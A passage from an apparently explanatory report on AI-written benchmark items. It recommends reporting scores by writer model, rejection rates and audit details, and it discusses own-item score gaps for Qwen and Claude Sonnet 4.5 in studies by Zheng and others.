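- every tested model's score on each writer's items;
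- the ranking without own-family items, and comparisons on items neither family wrote, with margins of error;
- the size of the human audit, how the auditors chose items, and the errors they found.

Published benchmarks often leave some of this out. Chen and Liu give exact versions for the tested models and the programs that set the answer keys, but name the writers only as Claude, GPT and Gemini. They tested three GPT models, so a reader can't tell which of them, if any, was tested on questions it had written. Pasternak and colleagues call GPT-4.1 the main writer of their office problems, but say that three models helped write the full set. Because several models worked on each case, nobody can rescore the benchmark with one writer's cases removed.

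Rejection rates show how much the checks shaped each writer's share of the benchmark. If one writer loses 5% of its drafts and another loses 40%, the checkers' preferences have influenced the second writer's surviving items much more. Zheng and colleagues recommend publishing these rates together with the items' discrimination, the mix of question formats, and the share of answers that a model graded.

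Zheng and colleagues published scores by writer for their English computer science test, along with the average difficulty of each writer's automatically scored items. The difficulty figures help show whether a model scores lower on its own questions because of a bias against them or because they are harder in general. Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower on Qwen's items than on everyone else's, but those items were about four points harder than other writers' for the tested models as a group, which is enough to explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.1 points lower on the items it wrote. These were only about three points harder, so roughly six points of its gap remain unexplained.
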